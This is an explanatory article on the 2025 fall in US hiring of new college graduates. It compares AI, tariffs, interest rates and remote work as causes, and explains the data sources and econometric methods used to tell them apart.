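# Why hiring of new college graduates fell in 2025: AI, tariffs and other causes

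## What happened to hiring of new graduates in 2025

About two million people in the United States finish a bachelor's degree each year, and most start looking for a full-time job around graduation. In 2025, new graduates faced the weakest job market since the pandemic. Unemployment among young graduates rose well above the rate for all workers. Employers posted fewer jobs on the recruiting sites students use, and companies that had planned to hire more graduates than the year before dropped most of the increase. The economy was not in a recession, and the national unemployment rate stayed a little above 4%.

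Economists disagree about the cause. Some blame generative AI tools such as ChatGPT, which can draft text and write computer code, work that offices used to give their newest staff. Others blame the 2025 tariffs and the uncertainty around them, the interest-rate rises of 2022 and 2023, a general reluctance to hire, or the spread of remote work. Luke Pardue of the Aspen Institute, a think tank, called the decline "a murder mystery" in *Young Graduates Face the Grimmest Job Market in Years* (Ember, 2026).

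Much of the public alarm goes back to two reports. Waldron, in *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*, traced most of the news stories to an April 2025 report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank) and a later one from the consultancy Oxford Economics. Both were about unemployment, which is different from hiring, and whether "collapse" is a fair word for 2025 depends partly on that difference.

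### What each measure counts

In official statistics, a job opening is a vacant position that an employer is actively trying to fill from outside the organization and where work could start within 30 days. The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates openings every month from a sample of workplaces in its Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS). The survey also covers hires (people added to a payroll during the month), quits and layoffs.

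A job posting is only an advertisement for a vacancy. A firm can post one vacancy on three websites, fill ten vacancies from one posting, or leave a posting up without intending to hire. Researchers still use postings because they can count them daily and sort them by occupation and by the experience an employer asks for.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes JOLTS data on job openings by industry, region and size of workplace, but not by the education a job requires, and it does not record whether the person hired has a degree. Because there is no official count of graduate openings, reports of a fall in them rely on substitutes: job ads on one platform, employers' stated hiring plans, or unemployment among graduates.

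Nationally, job openings in the JOLTS data had drifted below their pre-pandemic level by early 2026, while layoffs stayed low, as Ember reported. The share of workers quitting each month fell from 3% in March 2022 to about 2% in April 2025, according to *New grads are struggling to find jobs* (Morse, 2025). Fewer quits mean fewer openings for beginners, because a worker who leaves often sets off a chain of promotions that ends with an entry-level vacancy. Economists call the result a low-hire, low-fire market, in which firms keep their staff but take on few new people.

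The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force (people working or looking for work) that has no job and has searched for one in the past four weeks. It can rise without a fall in hiring if more people start looking for work. This partly explains the rise among young graduates. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, found that a growing share of them were looking for work and that their employment had not kept pace. The rate also leaves out people who want a job but are not looking for one. When *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) included them, the graduate rate was nearly two percentage points higher.

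Underemployment is a different complaint. An underemployed graduate has a job, but one that typically does not require a degree.

### The New York Fed series

The figures that most reporters quote come from a page that the New York Fed updates every quarter, with data back to 1990. The bank defines a recent graduate as someone aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. Poleg's *Graduate unemployment* explains that the bank builds the series from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. The bank leaves out people enrolled in school, adjusts for the season and publishes three-month moving averages. "All workers" means everyone in the labour force aged 16 to 65, with or without a degree.

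For most of the past 35 years, recent graduates had a lower unemployment rate than workers overall. Their advantage was widest in mid-2010, when about 7% of them were unemployed, compared with nearly 10% of all workers, according to Olson (2026) in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*. In his data, which are smoothed over twelve months, the advantage disappeared in February 2019 and has not returned. The graduate rate was still only 3.6% in March 2019, according to the New York Fed (2026). The table gives later rates relevant to 2025.

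| Period | Recent graduates unemployed | Recent graduates underemployed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 3.6% | – |
| January 2025 | 4.8% | 39% |
| March 2025 | 5.8% | 41% |
| June 2025 | 4.9% | – |
| Third quarter 2025 | 5.3% | – |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 5.7% | 42.5% |
| First quarter 2026 | 5.7% | 41.5% |
| Third quarter 2026 | 5.2% | 42.5% |

Press accounts of new graduates' unemployment rate in 2025 appear to conflict mostly because they cover different months. Morse gave 5.8%, while LendEDU's *College Grads Face 4.8% Unemployment* (2025) gave 4.8%, against 4.0% for all workers. Both cited the New York Fed. Cohen Booth's *What today's new college graduates are up against* (2025) gave 4.8% for January and 5.8% for the first quarter, and the reference site 1440 gives 4.9% for June, against 4.1% for all workers. If each figure averages the three months up to its date, the 5.8% covers the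 first quarter and the 4.9% covers the second. Their mean, 5.35%, is very close to the 5.3% that KSHB's *'It was pretty daunting'* (2025) reported for the first half of the year. The rate seems to have jumped and then dropped back, which would explain the gap without any revision to the data. The New York Fed does revise recent figures, though, and revision or rounding probably explains smaller mismatches, such as the rate for the end of 2025, which is 5.7% on the bank's own page and 5.6% in newspapers.

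The rate rose by a full point and fell by nearly as much within six months, even though the series is already smoothed, so single-quarter figures call for caution. Oxford Economics estimates that recent graduates are only about 5% of the workforce, so a household survey reaches few of them. Longer averages are safer. KSHB put the rate at 4.5% for the first half of 2024, which means it rose by about 0.8 points over the year to the first half of 2025.

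The rate kept rising, to 5.6% by early 2026, compared with 4.2% for all workers. Olson calculated that this 1.4-point gap was the widest on record. Young people without a degree had an even higher rate, 7.2%. Graduate unemployment then fell to 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026, its lowest in more than a year, according to a staff report on a New York news site, *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). National unemployment also fell, to 4.03% in November 2026, even though payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month, as Berger (2026) noted in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*.

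The deterioration looks much larger between some dates than others. From March 2019 to March 2026, the graduate unemployment rate rose by two percentage points, an increase of more than half. CBS News reported a smaller increase for graduates under 29, whose unemployment rate averaged 3.1% from 2017 to 2019 and 3.7% from 2022 to 2025. The second average includes the 2022 hiring boom, which hides much of the later deterioration.

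The series may also understate how hard it was for the class of 2025 to find work. It covers people aged 22 to 27, and most of the older ones found their first job before the market turned. In a hypothetical example with six year-groups of equal size, five have 4% unemployment and the newest has 8%. If the newest group's rate rises to 14%, the average for all six rises only from 4.7% to 5.7%. A one-point rise in the published rate could therefore accompany a much larger rise among the newest graduates.

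### Graduates in jobs that need no degree

Underemployment rose proportionally less than unemployment. It went from 39% in January 2025 to 41% that spring, according to NewsNation's *Recent college graduates increasingly unemployed, research finds*, and reached 42.5% in the last quarter, the highest since 2020. AcademicJobs, citing the bank's dashboard, puts it at about 41.5% in early 2026. By the third quarter it was back at 42.5%.

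The New York Fed classifies jobs using a federal questionnaire on the education each occupation requires, and it counts graduates with a master's or professional degree as well as those with only a bachelor's. The bank cautions that jobs that don't require a degree need not be unskilled or poorly paid. Wildavsky (2026) argues in *The Misplaced Panic Over "Underemployed" College Graduates* that alarm about underemployment is overdone because degrees still pay off.

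In late 2026, unemployment fell while underemployment rose slightly, as one would expect if some graduates had stopped waiting for better jobs and taken what was available. A survey by the job site ZipRecruiter is consistent with that explanation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that 77% of recent graduates in the survey landed a job within three months, up from 63% a year earlier. It also reported a ZipRecruiter economist's remark that the job might be in fast food or food delivery.

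### Listings and hiring plans

Job listings on Handshake, a recruitment platform for students and recent graduates, are the closest thing to a count of graduate vacancies. *US new college graduates face rising unemployment* (Minh Hieu, 2025) reports that these listings fell 15% between July 2024 and mid-April 2025 compared with the same months a year earlier. AcademicJobs reports a similar fall of 15 to 16% for the year to August 2025, and a rise of 26 to 30% in applications per listing. If total applications had stayed the same, a 15% fall in listings would have raised applications per listing by about 18%, so students must also have sent more applications, perhaps 7 to 10% more. Some of the despair about hundreds of unanswered applications comes from this increase. Handshake is only one company, and its listings also depend on which employers use it.

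The National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE), a trade body for campus recruiters and career offices, asks employers each autumn and again in the spring how many graduates they expect to hire from the next class compared with the last. In NACE's *Job Outlook 2025* (2024), employers planned to hire 7.3% more graduates from the class of 2025 than from the previous class. By the spring, after the first tariff announcements, the planned increase had fallen to 0.6%.

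The outlook changed abruptly, but employers still planned to hire 0.6% more graduates from the class of 2025 than from the class before, and that figure measures plans, not actual hires. NACE (2025) reports that in earlier spring surveys, employers planned to increase hiring by 31.6% for the class of 2022 and 3.9% for the class of 2023, then to cut it by 5.8% for the class of 2024. If every plan had come true, hiring from the class of 2025 would be about 1.5% below hiring from the class of 2022. This estimate is rough because a different set of employers answers each survey, but it suggests that the boom ended after 2022 and did not resume, and that hiring was weaker in 2024 than in 2025.

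Employers at first planned to hire only 1.6% more graduates from the class of 2026, according to NACE's *Hiring Flat for the College Class of 2026* (2025). The newest edition, NACE's *Outlook Brightens for College Class of 2026 Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), raised that to 5.6%, after what the association's president called two lacklustre years. In NACE's *Job Outlook 2026 Spring Update* (2026), 33.7% of employers planned to hire more graduates, 54.9% the same number and 11.4% fewer. Only 166 employers responded, and the figures for single industries rest on far fewer. In the 2025 edition, for example, the 22.6% increase for management consulting came from six firms.

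### The missing white-collar jobs

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* (November 2026) covers office work in general, not just new graduates. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, wrote it with RAISE US, a nonprofit for worker training. RAISE US launched with the backing of two dozen large companies and philanthropies, according to The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026).

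*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes research that found a shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs. The researchers projected the 2005–2019 growth trend to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs, and compared that with the actual 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place."

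Less than half of the 1.5 million consists of jobs that disappeared after April 2023. The rest is growth that would have occurred if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued, plus any gap that already existed by April 2023. The size of the shortfall therefore depends on whether that trend would have continued, and the researchers say that higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic over-hiring may explain part of it. The figure also covers workers of all ages. According to the report, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8% below its average since 2021 in the year to June 2026, while in the broader economy it hardly changed. If that is a proportional decline, an entry-level share of 20%, for example, would fall to between 18.4 and 19.4%.

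### Whether "collapse" is the word

Job listings on Handshake and the hiring growth that employers expected both fell steeply in 2025, with listings down by about a seventh. Graduates' unemployment and underemployment rates rose more gradually between January and the last quarter, by about 1 and 3.5 percentage points respectively. Quits and national job openings had been falling since 2022, and white-collar employment since the spring of 2023. Young workers' opinion of the job market fell the most. Only 20% told Gallup in late 2025 that it was a good time to find a quality job, down from 62% in October 2021, Axios reported.

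Some counts of early-career jobs rose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization,'* reported that the consultancy PwC found 11 million early-career postings worldwide in 2025, up from 7.3 million in 2018. That count is global, and comparing 2025 with 2018 leaves out the boom and the drop in between, so it is weak evidence about American graduates in 2025. PwC's explanation is that employers now ask more of the people they hire into junior posts, which would keep beginners out without reducing the number of postings.

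In July 2026, the economist Timothy Taylor wrote on his blog, Conversable Economist, that the New York Fed's chart showed a real change but no "job apocalypse", with unemployment only a little over 5%. That seems right for recent graduates as a group. The numbers fit a decline that began around 2022 and became steeper for beginners in 2025 better than they fit a collapse. It is unclear whether this is also true of the newest class alone, because none of these series directly counts how many of its members were hired.

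Four shocks came early enough that they could have contributed to the fall in hiring of new graduates. Economists struggle to separate the effects of the interest rate rises from those of ChatGPT, in large part because the two arrived only eight months apart.

- **March 2020:** the pandemic sends office workers home, and many of their jobs stay wholly or partly remote afterwards.
- **March 2022:** the Federal Reserve starts raising its policy interest rate from near zero. By July 2023 the rate is above 5%.
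- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **February to April 2025:** the Trump administration imposes tariffs on China, Canada and Mexico, then on 2 April announces them for nearly every trading partner.

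## How economists separate one cause from another

Economists can't observe what 2025 would have been like without ChatGPT or without tariffs. This matters little when a shock is large and sudden. Unemployment jumped within weeks of the start of the pandemic, and the cause was clear without advanced statistics. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, suggests in *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) that AI's effects may look more like those of the internet or of trade with China. Those effects built up over years while much else was changing, so economists still argue about their size.

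Researchers compare groups that a cause should affect to different degrees. If AI can do the work of a junior programmer but not of a junior electrician, hiring of junior programmers should fall relative to hiring of junior electricians once employers start using it. Higher interest rates should reduce hiring of builders more than hiring of nurses.

### Difference-in-differences

Suppose that in 2022 the employers in a town hire 100 young programmers and 100 young electricians, and that in 2025 they hire 70 programmers and 90 electricians. Hiring of programmers fell by 30, but hiring of electricians, whose work AI can hardly do, also fell by 10. If programmers would have lost those 10 hires anyway, AI accounts for the other 20:

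(70 − 100) − (90 − 100) = −20

Economists call this difference-in-differences because it subtracts one group's change over time from another's. The subtraction removes fixed differences between the two occupations and anything that changed equally for both.

The result is reliable only if, without the cause, the average outcome in both groups would have changed by the same amount. In *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) call this the parallel trends assumption. The groups may start at different levels. The method also assumes that the cause has no effect before it begins. Tariffs may violate this second assumption, since an employer who expected them after the November 2024 election could have stopped hiring months before April 2025.

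The comparison group must also be unaffected by what happens to the other group. If ten graduates become electricians instead of programmers, hiring falls by ten for programmers and rises by ten for electricians. The difference-in-differences is then 20, twice the number of programming jobs lost.

The method also leaves out anything that affects both groups equally. In the first example, the estimate excludes the ten hires that each occupation lost. A relative fall in hiring for AI-exposed jobs therefore doesn't show how much of the overall fall in graduate hiring AI caused, and a general hiring freeze could greatly reduce graduate hiring without affecting the estimate.

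Real studies cover hundreds of occupations over many months, so researchers use a regression, a calculation that finds the numbers that best fit all the data at once. With a single cause, the version in Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, a study of hiring in four countries, comes down to this:

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + b\,(Z_i \times Post_t) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$y_{it}$ is the outcome in occupation $i$ and period $t$, for example the percentage of new hires who are juniors. The occupation effect $\alpha_i$ captures lasting differences between occupations, and the period effect $\delta_t$ captures changes common to all occupations in that period. $Z_i$ is the occupation's exposure to the cause. $Post_t$ is 1 after the cause arrives and 0 before, so exposure counts only afterwards. $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the variation that the other terms don't explain. Economists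 want to estimate $b$, the extra change in the outcome for each additional unit of exposure. With two periods and two occupations, one with an exposure of 1 and the other with an exposure of 0, $b$ is the −20 from the example.

Occupations differ in how exposed they are to AI, and their employers may also differ in how strongly they react to the same exposure. If employers of programmers react more strongly than employers of electricians, the gap in hiring between the two occupations mixes the effect of more exposure with the difference in sensitivity. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna, 2021) shows that ruling this out requires a stronger assumption than ordinary parallel trends, and that the usual check on parallel trends can't distinguish between the two assumptions.

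### Event studies and pre-trends

That usual check is an event study. Instead of one $b$ for the whole period after the event, the researcher estimates a separate $b_\tau$ for every period $\tau$ except a base period:

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \sum_{\tau \neq base} b_\tau\,(Z_i \times 1[t=\tau]) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

The term $1[t=\tau]$ is 1 in period $\tau$ and 0 in all others, so each $b_\tau$ measures how much the gap between more and less exposed occupations changed between the base period and period $\tau$. Researchers plot these estimates as a line, usually with a shaded band showing the statistical uncertainty.

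*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, describes what the line should look like if AI reduced hiring. It should stay close to zero before ChatGPT's release. A lasting gap should open at some point afterwards, and a gap that keeps growing would fit gradual adoption of AI especially well.

A pre-trend is a gap that was already changing before the event. Here are two invented event studies, in percentage points relative to 2022.

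| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a pre-trend | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −3 | −6 | −9 |
| With a pre-trend | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −6 | −9 |

The two rows are identical from 2022 onwards. In the second, exposed occupations lost three points every year, so there is no sign that ChatGPT changed anything. Subtracting the average for 2019 to 2021 from the average for 2023 to 2025 gives −6 for the first row and −12 for the second. This simple comparison would therefore make AI's effect look larger in the second row, where there is less evidence of one.

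The choice of base period matters because of the pandemic. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) reports that highly exposed occupations gained employment in 2020 and 2021, as professional work went remote. Measuring from 2021 rather than 2019 therefore makes a return to normal look like damage.

The estimates for the years before the event serve as placebo tests because, as *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) explains, a cause should show no effect before it arrives. Passing such a test is reassuring but proves little. Roth and colleagues point out that when data are noisy, the test often misses drifts large enough to matter, and that relying only on studies that pass it introduces another bias. They describe a more careful approach, which assumes that any unrelated drift after the event was no larger than the largest one before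 it, and then checks whether the estimated effect still holds. No test of earlier years can catch a second cause that arrived at about the same time as the first, as happened with ChatGPT and the interest-rate rises.

### How researchers score exposure to AI

Many studies take their exposure scores from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They started from O*NET, a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations down into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and the AI model GPT-4 then judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. There were three main ratings:

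- **E0:** no, or only with a loss of quality.
- **E1:** yes, with a tool like ChatGPT alone.
- **E2:** only with additional software built on top of the model.

Most later studies use a score that Eloundou and colleagues label β. It equals the share of an occupation's tasks rated E1 plus half the share rated E2. The half weight allows for the extra investment in additional software. For example, an occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which three are E1, four E2 and three E0, scores 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. The average occupation scored 0.30 when humans rated the tasks and 0.34 when GPT-4 did, although the two gave a task the same rating only about two thirds of the time.

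Researchers often rank occupations by this score and divide them into exposure quintiles. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the payroll study central to the argument that AI reduced graduate hiring, uses this method.

Other scores are based on what people do with AI. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), Handa, Tamkin and their Anthropic colleagues had Claude match a million of its conversations with users to the O*NET tasks they most resembled. They also sorted the conversations into automation use, in which a user hands over a whole task, such as formatting a document, and complementary use, in which a user revises a draft with Claude, asks for an explanation or has finished work checked. Automation use made up 43% of conversations and complementary use 57%.

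Anthropic's 2026 report combines the two approaches in a measure called observed exposure. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as feasible and Claude's usage records show enough work-related use. Fully automated use gets full weight, complementary use gets half, and each task is weighted by the time workers spend on it.

### What a score does not show

These scores don't measure whether employers adopted AI, and Eloundou and colleagues made no prediction about adoption. For example, they gave the highest rating to authorizing drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for this task. Legal limits, missing software or the need for a human check can all prevent employers from using AI for a task it could do. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* compares a score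 that combines several exposure measures with a 2024 survey of workers' own AI use. Across 333 occupations, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Scores based on Claude conversations come closer to measuring real use, but the user may not hold the job associated with the task. A question about nutrition might come from a dietitian or from someone who wants to lose weight. Handa and colleagues left out business customers and couldn't see what users did with the answers. Claude's users also aren't representative of the workforce. When *Who Uses AI?* (2026) reweighted the data to match national employment, estimates that relied on such scores shrank by 42 to 93%.

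An occupation's β score is the same for a trainee as for someone with thirty years' experience, so it can't by itself explain why beginners would suffer most. To explain that, researchers need evidence on which tasks employers give to beginners. The score also doesn't distinguish between a tool that replaces a worker and one that makes the worker faster.

Scores also depend on the rater. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication in which three newer AI models applied the 2023 rating rules, and average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. A proportional change in every score would leave the quintiles the same, but the models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work, so some occupations probably move between quintiles.

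Random errors in an AI exposure score usually pull the estimated effect towards zero, because they put some heavily exposed occupations in the wrong group. A study that uses an inaccurate score and finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that AI had none. Errors that follow a pattern can push the estimate either way.

### Confounders

A confounder is another cause that affects the same occupations at about the same time. Suppose that remote work reduces the junior share of hires by 4 percentage points for each unit of exposure to it, and that AI has no effect at all. Suppose also that the two exposures move together: an occupation that scores one unit higher on AI scores, on average, 0.8 units higher on remote work. A researcher who looks only at AI will find that the junior share fell by 3.2 points for each unit of AI exposure:

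estimated AI effect = true AI effect + (effect of remote work × 0.8) = 0 + (−4 × 0.8) = −3.2

More data won't help, because the 3.2 points are a real difference between occupations. Only the explanation is wrong.

Economists can address this by including both exposures in the regression, which then compares occupations that are equally suited to remote work but differ in exposure to AI. This is possible because the two exposures don't always go together. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that receptionists, bank tellers and file clerks have fairly high AI exposure but can't work from home, while lawyers and family therapists can work from home and have relatively low AI exposure. In the invented example, the junior share would fall among the therapists and stay the same among the receptionists.

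If there are few such jobs, the estimates become uncertain, and Lambert and Schindler found that the two exposures overlap heavily. The regression can also attribute part of AI's effect to remote work if the AI score is much noisier than the remote-work score.

Some confounders affect whole firms. A bank that loses business when interest rises may cut hiring in every department, and if banks employ many people in AI-exposed jobs, the cut will look like an effect of AI. Firm-time effects address this by replacing the common period effect, $\delta_t$, with a separate one for each firm, $\delta_{ft}$ for firm $f$ in month $t$. The regression then compares more and less exposed jobs inside the same bank in the same month. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't remove confounders that affect particular occupations. If the bank's analysts work from home and its security guards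 don't, an effect of remote work can still look like an effect of AI.

Economists can also compare young workers with older workers in the same occupations. If higher interest rates were hurting programmers in general, 45-year-old programmers should suffer as well. The comparison is less useful for ruling out causes that mainly affect beginners, such as remote work and a general hiring freeze.

### When a control removes a true effect

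Controlling for a factor can hide a real effect, and education is the main example. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that generative AI may be best at replacing knowledge that people can write down and teach, which is largely what students learn at university. The share of workers in an occupation who have a degree may then partly measure how easily AI can do the job, so controlling for it could hide some of AI's effect.

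Suppose AI is the only cause of the decline, and it reduces hiring in proportion to how much of a job consists of such textbook knowledge. Suppose also that the degree share measures this perfectly. A researcher who controls for the degree share compares occupations with equal amounts of textbook knowledge, where AI has reduced hiring equally. The estimated effect of AI is therefore zero, even though AI caused the whole decline.

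On the other hand, graduates' jobs may have suffered for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. In that case, leaving out the control exaggerates AI's role. We can't tell from the data alone which description is right, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat their estimates with and without the control as the two ends of a range, which seems the most honest approach.

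Firm-time effects can hide a real effect in the same way. If a company buys AI tools and then cuts hiring equally in all its jobs, the firm-time effect absorbs the cut.

### What each cause predicts

No single comparison is decisive, so the table lists the changes we would expect to see if each cause had acted alone. The predictions for AI assume that it replaces textbook knowledge but complements experience, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose. Those for remote work follow Lambert and Schindler's argument that distance makes beginners more expensive to supervise and slower to learn. The tariff row is an inference from how tariffs and uncertainty affect employers.

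| Cause | Start date | Industries and jobs | Ages | Education levels | Countries | Hires or layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | After November 2022, growing with adoption | Jobs with tasks AI can do, in any industry | Beginners most | Graduates most, but also non-graduates in exposed office jobs | Wherever employers adopt AI | Fewer hires first, layoffs possible later |
| Tariffs and policy uncertainty | Early 2025, or late 2024 if employers anticipated them | Manufacturers, importers and exporters most; uncertainty spreads further | All ages; postponed hiring hurts new entrants most | No special effect on graduates | United States most, then close trading partners | Postponed hires; layoffs where costs rise sharply |
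| Interest rates | After March 2022, easing some time after rates fall | Construction and other businesses that depend on borrowing or investors' money | All ages | Both, depending on the industry | Countries where rates rose sharply | Fewer hires and more layoffs |
| General hiring freeze | When hires and quits began to fall, around 2022 | All, whatever their AI exposure | People looking for a first job | Both, at the age when each group starts work | Countries with few hires and few layoffs | Fewer hires, few layoffs |
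| Remote work | From 2020, or later if employers adjusted slowly | Remotable jobs | Beginners most | Mostly graduates | Countries where remote work lasted | Fewer junior hires, no rise in layoffs |

Almost every cause in the table would hurt beginners, mostly by reducing hiring, so evidence that young people are struggling to get hired rather than losing jobs does little to separate the causes. Start dates are more useful, especially for tariffs, which can't explain a decline that was already under way in 2023. It also helps to look at jobs that two causes would affect differently, such as receptionists when comparing AI with remote work. More than one cause can be at work. Tariffs could have deepened a decline that interest rates began, so evidence for one cause isn't necessarily evidence against the others.

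## The case that AI is the cause

Some economists suspect that AI has reduced hiring of people aged 22 to 25 in jobs where it can do much of the work. Employers have hired fewer of them since ChatGPT's release, while employment of older people in the same occupations has held up. These economists don't argue that AI has reduced employment in general. The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which is the main evidence for this case, found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in its sample rose by about 6%, and even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI it rose by about 4%.

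### Why AI would hurt beginners first

The argument starts from a distinction between codified and tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge, such as the rules of accounting or the syntax of a programming language, is formal and written down, so people can learn it from courses, textbooks and manuals. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, mentors and experience with many real cases. For example, a senior accountant may sense that a client's figures are wrong but struggle to explain how she knows.

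New graduates have a lot of codified knowledge and little tacit knowledge. Language models learn from text, so they reproduce codified knowledge best. Employers have long given beginners work that relies on codified knowledge and that a senior colleague can check quickly. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, gives routine research, analysis and writing as examples of junior work that AI can now largely do. Experienced staff still have to decide what to research and whether the answer is any good. On this account, AI replaces beginners and lets experienced staff make these decisions for more projects at once.

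Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that higher productivity could reduce or increase employment. For example, a consultancy might have four beginners who each write five reports a month. If AI lets each of them write ten, two can produce the same 20 reports, and the firm may leave its next two vacancies unfilled. But if cheaper reports attract more clients and demand rises to 40, the firm needs all four. The case that AI caused the fall in hiring therefore depends on what happened to jobs.

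To look for signs of the mechanism, the researchers had a small OpenAI model score 7,514 job titles from one to ten, once for codified knowledge and once for tacit knowledge. Among 22 to 25-year-olds, employment grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores. Among older workers, it grew faster in occupations with high tacit scores. This evidence is suggestive at best. The model worked from examples that the researchers had sorted themselves, such as mathematics and law under codified knowledge and negotiation under tacit. The codified score also overlaps heavily with education. When the researchers control for the share of graduates in each occupation, the result for the younger workers is no longer statistically significant, though the result for older workers remains significant.

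### The payroll records

ADP, the largest US payroll company, runs payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million workers. The study uses records for 3.5 to 5 million of these workers a month, all full-time, from January 2021 to June 2026. It includes only firms with records in every month, so that a large employer signing up with ADP isn't mistaken for a rise in hiring. A second, smaller sample goes back to January 2018.

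ADP assigns each job title to an occupation, and the researchers matched each occupation to its AI exposure score. About 30% of the records have no job title. Where possible, the researchers filled the gap with the worker's most recent earlier title or, if there was none, the next one. Leaving the gaps unfilled gives a similar pattern with slightly smaller declines.

Unlike job postings, these records show actual employment, and they cover enough workers to track small groups. The Current Population Survey reaches only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 each month, and its estimates for such groups often change by 20% or more from month to month.

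The sample isn't representative of the whole economy. It has too many large firms, manufacturers and wholesalers, and too few shops and restaurants. Its employment grew by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 3.1% for all US payrolls outside farming, perhaps because firms that survive for years tend to be growing. If entry-level jobs have moved to start-ups, the study would miss them. The study also groups workers by age and occupation, not by education, so its 22 to 25-year-olds are not the same group as recent graduates. Many customer service representatives, who are in the most exposed quintile, have no degree.

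### How an 11% fall becomes a 19% gap

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22 to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations now have 89 and the others 110. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would also have 110, so they are 21 short, or 19% of 110:

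1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19

Only 11 of those 21 percentage points are lost jobs, and the other ten are growth in less exposed occupations. For the whole age group, the two changes nearly cancel out. The exposed quintiles had 57% of the group's jobs in 2022, so their decline reduced its total employment by about six percentage points, and growth elsewhere added back about four. Total employment of 22 to 25-year-olds fell by 1.9%, while employment grew in every older group, by as much as 11% for those aged 35 to 40.

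Earlier versions of the study reported a headline decline of 13%, using data to July 2025, and then 16%, using data to September 2025. Both were calculated differently from the 19%, so the three figures should not be read as one worsening series. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explained in the first version that the 13% was the decline that remained after they used firm-time effects to control for shocks to individual firms. The 19% is a simple comparison of growth rates with no such control. They now prefer the simple comparison because it requires no modelling choices, and because changes in how they processed the data affected the estimates with firm-time effects more.

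On the new measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it widened by four points over the next eleven months. That is about 0.36 points a month, compared with about 0.47 over the previous 32 months. The researchers reasonably describe the widening as steady, but it did not accelerate, even though many more businesses were using AI by then.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which produced the study, also publishes a monthly dashboard. In the October 2026 edition, employment of young women had fallen over the past year by 5.4% in the most exposed quintile and by 3.6% in the least exposed. Employment of young men had fallen by 3.1% in the most exposed quintile and grown by 1.1% in the least exposed. At least for women, much of the latest decline is not specific to jobs that AI can do.

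### Young workers, and fewer hires

The age pattern is one of the strongest parts of the case, because a slump in an occupation should hurt its older workers too. The table's first column of figures compares employment growth in the most and least exposed quintiles. The other two columns show how growth varied with automation use and complementary use of AI, which Anthropic distinguishes in its records of Claude conversations.

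| Age | Most exposed quintile minus least exposed (percentage points) | Per standard deviation of automation use | Per standard deviation of complementary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.8 | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −3.6 | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −0.6 | +1.5 |

In the first of these columns, only the figure for the youngest group is clearly different from zero. The decline is also spread across many occupations. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds rose in about 60% of the least exposed occupations but in only about 30% of the most exposed.

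Young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen behind employment in the least exposed ones because of weaker hiring, not more departures. The researchers counted a hire when someone appeared on a firm's payroll who had not been there the month before, and a departure when someone disappeared from it. Since 2022, the rates of hiring and departure have both fallen at all ages. Among young people, the departure rate dropped no less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones. If firms were dismissing young staff and replacing them with software, it would have fallen less in the most exposed occupations, or risen.

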